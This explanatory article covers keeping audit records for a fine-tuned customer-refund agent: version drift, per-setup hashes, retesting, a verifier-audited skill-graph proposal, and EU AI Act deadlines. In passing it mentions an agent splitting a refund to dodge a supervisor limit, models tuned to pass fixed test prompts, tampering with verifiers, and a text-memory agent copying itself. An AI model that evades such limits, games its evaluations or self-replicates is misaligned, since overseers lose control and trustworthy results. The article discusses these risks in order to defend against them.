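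The time between audits isn't a reliable guide to whether a record still matches the current model either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 kept the same name and settings, yet its preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks.

Replacement models had the same kind of bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite founders much more money when it funded them, while its successor mostly favored them by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly disappeared.

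Providers also give little notice. OpenAI and Mistral both state a six-month notice period for generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in this study. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its website's changelog, which software that only reads the model's responses wouldn't find.

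Facchini recommends recording the model version in every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. Running an open model on its own machines would be a simpler safeguard for the shop, because nobody else could then replace the weights.

### Binding each record to one checkpoint

The shop has to separate the history of its model from claims about the model's behavior. Adapter 27b8 will always have come from the conversations with hash 81d4, so that entry never expires. A finding that the agent sends large refunds to a supervisor applies only to the setup somebody tested, so it should lapse when that setup changes. The shop keeps the old finding, marked as lapsed, in case somebody later asks about a refund from that period.

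An agent's test results depend on more than its weights. In Kaplan's tests, for example, turning off a model's reasoning exposed hidden drift. The shop's software can therefore hash the base model, the adapters, the program that chooses between them, the standing instructions, the tools and the settings, then hash that list of hashes into one identifier. Every test result and customer conversation carries this identifier. If the running agent's identifier has no valid test result, the software can send all refunds to a person until somebody tests the agent.

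This costs little storage, but it makes trivial edits expensive. Correcting a comma in the standing instructions would cancel every result. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the response to the kind of change:

- A large shift in abilities or in refusals of harmful requests calls for a full new evaluation.
- A smaller drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts calls for updated documentation.
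- A change to a component, such as the standing instructions or a filter, calls for disclosure within a set time.

The shop could likewise run a short test after a minor edit and the full set after any training. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and warn that a provider may tune its model to the fixed prompts while its behavior on other prompts drifts. Regularly changing some of the prompts reduces this problem.

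A team that uses a model through a provider's API can't hash the weights. It can save the version name returned with each response and send the same few dozen requests every week. These checks may reveal a change, but they can't prove that nothing has changed.

### Rerunning the skill document as tests

Once the skill is in the weights, the refund document is most useful as a list of things to test. With ten instructions, four kinds of request for each and ten repeats, one round takes 400 conversations. The baselines are the same 400 conversations run on the untrained model, once with the document in its prompt and once without it. They only need to be rerun when the base model, the document or the tests change. A shop that updates its agent weekly would run about 20,800 test conversations a year, plus the baselines.

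The supervisor rule needs more tests than a rule about tone. If the agent passes 40 tests without a failure, the formula that Choi and colleagues apply to training runs puts its failure rate on requests the rule covers below 5.6% at 90% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 230 passes without a failure.

The larger burden is people's time. Somebody has to write the requests and check a sample of the grading, then do both again when the manager edits the document. The shop should also keep some of the tests out of its training data. If it trains the agent on the requests the agent failed, a better score may show only that the agent has learned those requests.

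The shop can look for habits missing from the document by giving the old and new agents the same recent customer requests and having a person read the conversations in which the two agents acted differently. A difference may be an improvement, so the reading takes judgment as well as time.

### Separate adapters, and rules that stay in text

Keeping each skill in its own frozen adapter limits how much testing an update requires. After adding a delivery adapter, the shop needs to test only that adapter, the program that chooses between the two adapters, and requests that involve both skills. But the shop also has to maintain that program, which will sometimes choose the wrong adapter.

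Some rules, such as the $200 limit, should stay in the prompt rather than the weights, because the number is arbitrary, a mistake is costly and the manager may change it next month. "Refunds above $200 must go to a supervisor" is about ten tokens, so an agent that takes 30 steps would reread about 300 tokens, compared with up to 150,000 for a full skill document at Microsoft's recommended maximum. The shop can train the rest of the procedure into the weights and still avoid most of the rereading.

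However, putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, as the missed requirements in Dantanarayana and colleagues' tests showed. A program that enforces the rule is more reliable. For the supervisor rule, the payment software could block any refund that would take an order's total refunds above the limit unless a supervisor has approved it. This would also stop the agent from splitting a $300 refund in two to avoid the limit. This approach requires an engineer and only works for rules a program can check, so it wouldn't help with "be generous with loyal customers".

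If the training conversations all follow a $200 limit, the agent may keep using it after the written limit changes to $300. Training on many different limits, each stated in the prompt, should teach the agent to look up the number, but the shop would need to test whether it does.

### The Audited Skill-Graph proposal

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards*, propose a system that produces evidence for each new skill as part of training. It is for agents that go on learning after deployment, and it works in a loop:

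1. The agent handles tasks while software logs every tool call and result.
2. A compiler finds a reusable sequence of steps in a successful run and turns it into a short program or template. It also writes down what must be true before the skill runs and what must be true afterward.
3. A verifier, which the agent can't modify, replays the candidate on tasks held back for testing and checks each condition.
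4. A skill that passes joins a graph, in which the links show which skills can follow one another and what to do if one fails.
5. The verifier saves an evidence bundle with the tool calls, the test results, the hashes, and the versions of the verifier and the test environment.

For the refund skill, the condition beforehand could be that the order number is valid. Afterward, the payment must not exceed the order price, and a supervisor must have approved any payment above $200.

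The training program calculates the agent's reward from the same evidence, with separate scores for valid tool calls, correct results, reuse of verified skills, correct combinations of skills and efficient use of memory. An auditor could recalculate each score later. OpenAI's goblin investigation depended on having such separate scores. The shop can also rerun the original tests on every new checkpoint. Each verified skill is a program outside the weights, so it still works if the model drifts, though the model's decision about when to use it can change.

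The proposal is largely untested. Huang and Huang published a small working prototype that can build a skill from a task the agent solved with one tool call, replay it and save the result. The paper contains a plan for evaluating the full system but no results, so it doesn't show whether the method prevents forgetting or how much compute the replays need.

The paper also describes several weaknesses. The audit is worthless if an attacker can alter the verifier or the stored evidence. Replays are difficult when the outside world changes, and evidence bundles may contain personal data. Conditions can be loose enough to let a faulty skill through or strict enough to keep out a useful one. Training may also favor behavior that is easy to verify, so an agent could learn to satisfy every written condition on refunds and still treat customers badly.

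### A complete record for the refund skill

The shop's record could look like this after it trains and tests the refund adapter. The figures are invented, and an instruction counts as followed if the agent obeys it in at least 95% of its tests.

| Entry | Content | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Skill document | Version 1.3, hash 3f9a, limit $200. Full text archived. Not in the agent's prompt | Never |
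| Training data | 10,000 conversations, hash 81d4. Name and version of the model that wrote the answers, and its full prompt. Raw and edited copies archived | Never, but the shop notes any deletions |
| Training run | Code and settings 6a20, base model e95c, resulting adapter 27b8 | Never |
| Reliability of the recipe | 22 adapters trained, none failed, so the failure rate is probably below 10% | When the data, settings or base model change |
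| Setup tested | Adapter 27b8 alone on base model e95c, reasoning off, with hashes of the standing instructions and tools. Tested December 1, 2026 | Never, as a description of the test |
| Baselines | The base model follows 4 of 10 instructions without the document and 9 with it | When the base model, document or tests change |
| Result | The agent follows 7 of 10, which is 60% of the document's effect. It fails two rules about tone and one about gift receipts | When anything in the setup changes |
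| Supervisor rule | 228 of 230 large refunds went to a supervisor. Both failures involved angry customers | When anything in the setup changes |
| Side effects | Refusals of harmful requests before and after training, with the noise between two identical test rounds | When anything in the setup changes |
| Not tested | Foreign currencies, and refunds combined with delivery complaints | When somebody tests them |
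| Expiry date | March 1, 2027, even if nothing changes | Not applicable |
| Approval | Compliance officer's signature. Latest log hash sent to the outside auditor | Never |

The fixed date is there because customers can change while the weights stay the same. For example, a new trick for getting refunds may spread online, and the December tests won't include it.

If the manager raises the limit to $300 in the document, the baselines lapse, and the shop has to decide whether to retrain. If the shop instead adds a delivery adapter, the agent's setup changes, so the behavioral results lapse, but the history of the refund adapter remains accurate.

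The entry for untested cases may be the most useful one in a dispute. If the $450 refund was in a foreign currency, an investigator would know from it that the tests had not covered such refunds.

### Should agents learn in text or in weights?

Much of this record would be unnecessary if agents kept everything they learned in text, as some researchers recommend. They are concerned about continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning while it works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are hard to interpret and can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. If an agent saves what it learns as text, people can read the changes, filter out the bad ones and delete them all if the agent strays too far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued similarly in January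 that a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Its *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests limiting how far a model may drift before somebody must test it again, and strictly separating the parts that learn from the parts that control safe behavior.

People disagree about whether text can replace weight updates. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a long prompt and a good memory can do so for most practical purposes, partly because updating weights on the job usually causes catastrophic forgetting. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant suggests that a model can leave notes for itself, such as where to look first for a certain kind of bug. Another replies that notes aren't adequate for "real" continual learning,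 because a model can follow written steps without understanding them. On this view, an agent would need to change its weights to master an entirely new field.

Keeping knowledge in text also creates safety problems. The essay on safety and alignment points out that an agent whose knowledge is all in files could copy itself by copying those files, without anyone stealing its weights. Testing gets harder as the files accumulate, because evaluators can't easily recreate months of realistic memories before release.

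Training a skill into the weights makes the most sense for open-ended learning, and a refund procedure isn't open-ended. It has ten instructions, fits easily in a prompt and changes when a manager decides it should. The shop's only strong reason to put it in the weights is the cost of having the agent reread it. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent save new lessons as text, have a person review them, and train the approved ones into a new adapter every few months. Each training run then starts from reviewed text, and the shop has fewer records to renew.

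### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI it classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of those rules and took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from | Relevance to the refund agent |
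|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as large language models | August 2, 2025 | Apply to the base model's developer |
| Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | The shop's customers must know |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Probably none |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | None |

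A refund agent is probably not high-risk. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or denies people loans. If the shop trained a skill for screening job applicants into the same agent, that use would be on the list.

For high-risk systems, the Act as published in 2024 has four requirements that bear on these records:

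- **Technical documentation.** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must write it before release and keep it up to date. It covers the training methods, the origin of the data, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
- **Logs.** The system must automatically record events while it operates.
- **Retention.** The provider keeps the documentation for ten years, and the provider and the company using the system keep the logs for at least six months.
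- **Substantial modification.** This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new assessment.

These duties don't apply yet. The amendment postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rules on documentation, logs and retention, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the amendment as mainly an adjustment of deadlines that keeps the Act's basic approach. European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October, so companies have little official guidance on how detailed the records must be.

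Developers of general-purpose models already have to document their training and testing, with exemptions for many openly licensed models. The shop wouldn't become such a developer by training an adapter. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for companies that modify a model, which is a third of the computing power used in the original training. A refund adapter would need a tiny fraction of that.

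A retained skill document wouldn't satisfy the high-risk rules by itself. It could go in the technical documentation to describe what the developer wanted the system to do, but it contains no training data or test results, and it isn't a log of what the agent did. The full refund record would come much closer to satisfying the rules if the shop also logged the agent's actions.

Retraining raises the question of whether a system has been substantially modified. Abraham and Bucknall criticize terms like "substantial modification" because regulators rarely tie them to measurable changes in behavior. Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in its original assessment and documentation don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could describe its planned retraining there, along with the tests that each new adapter must pass. An update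 that failed those tests would fall outside the plan.

Some legal scholars doubt that this kind of regulation will work for models that never stop changing. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool gradually trains the tool to discriminate illegally. It isn't obvious who should be liable, because the developer released a fair model, a software company adapted it for insurers, and the insurance agent never intended the harm. A court might need a log of each update and who made it to establish when the discrimination began, though the log wouldn't settle who is liable.
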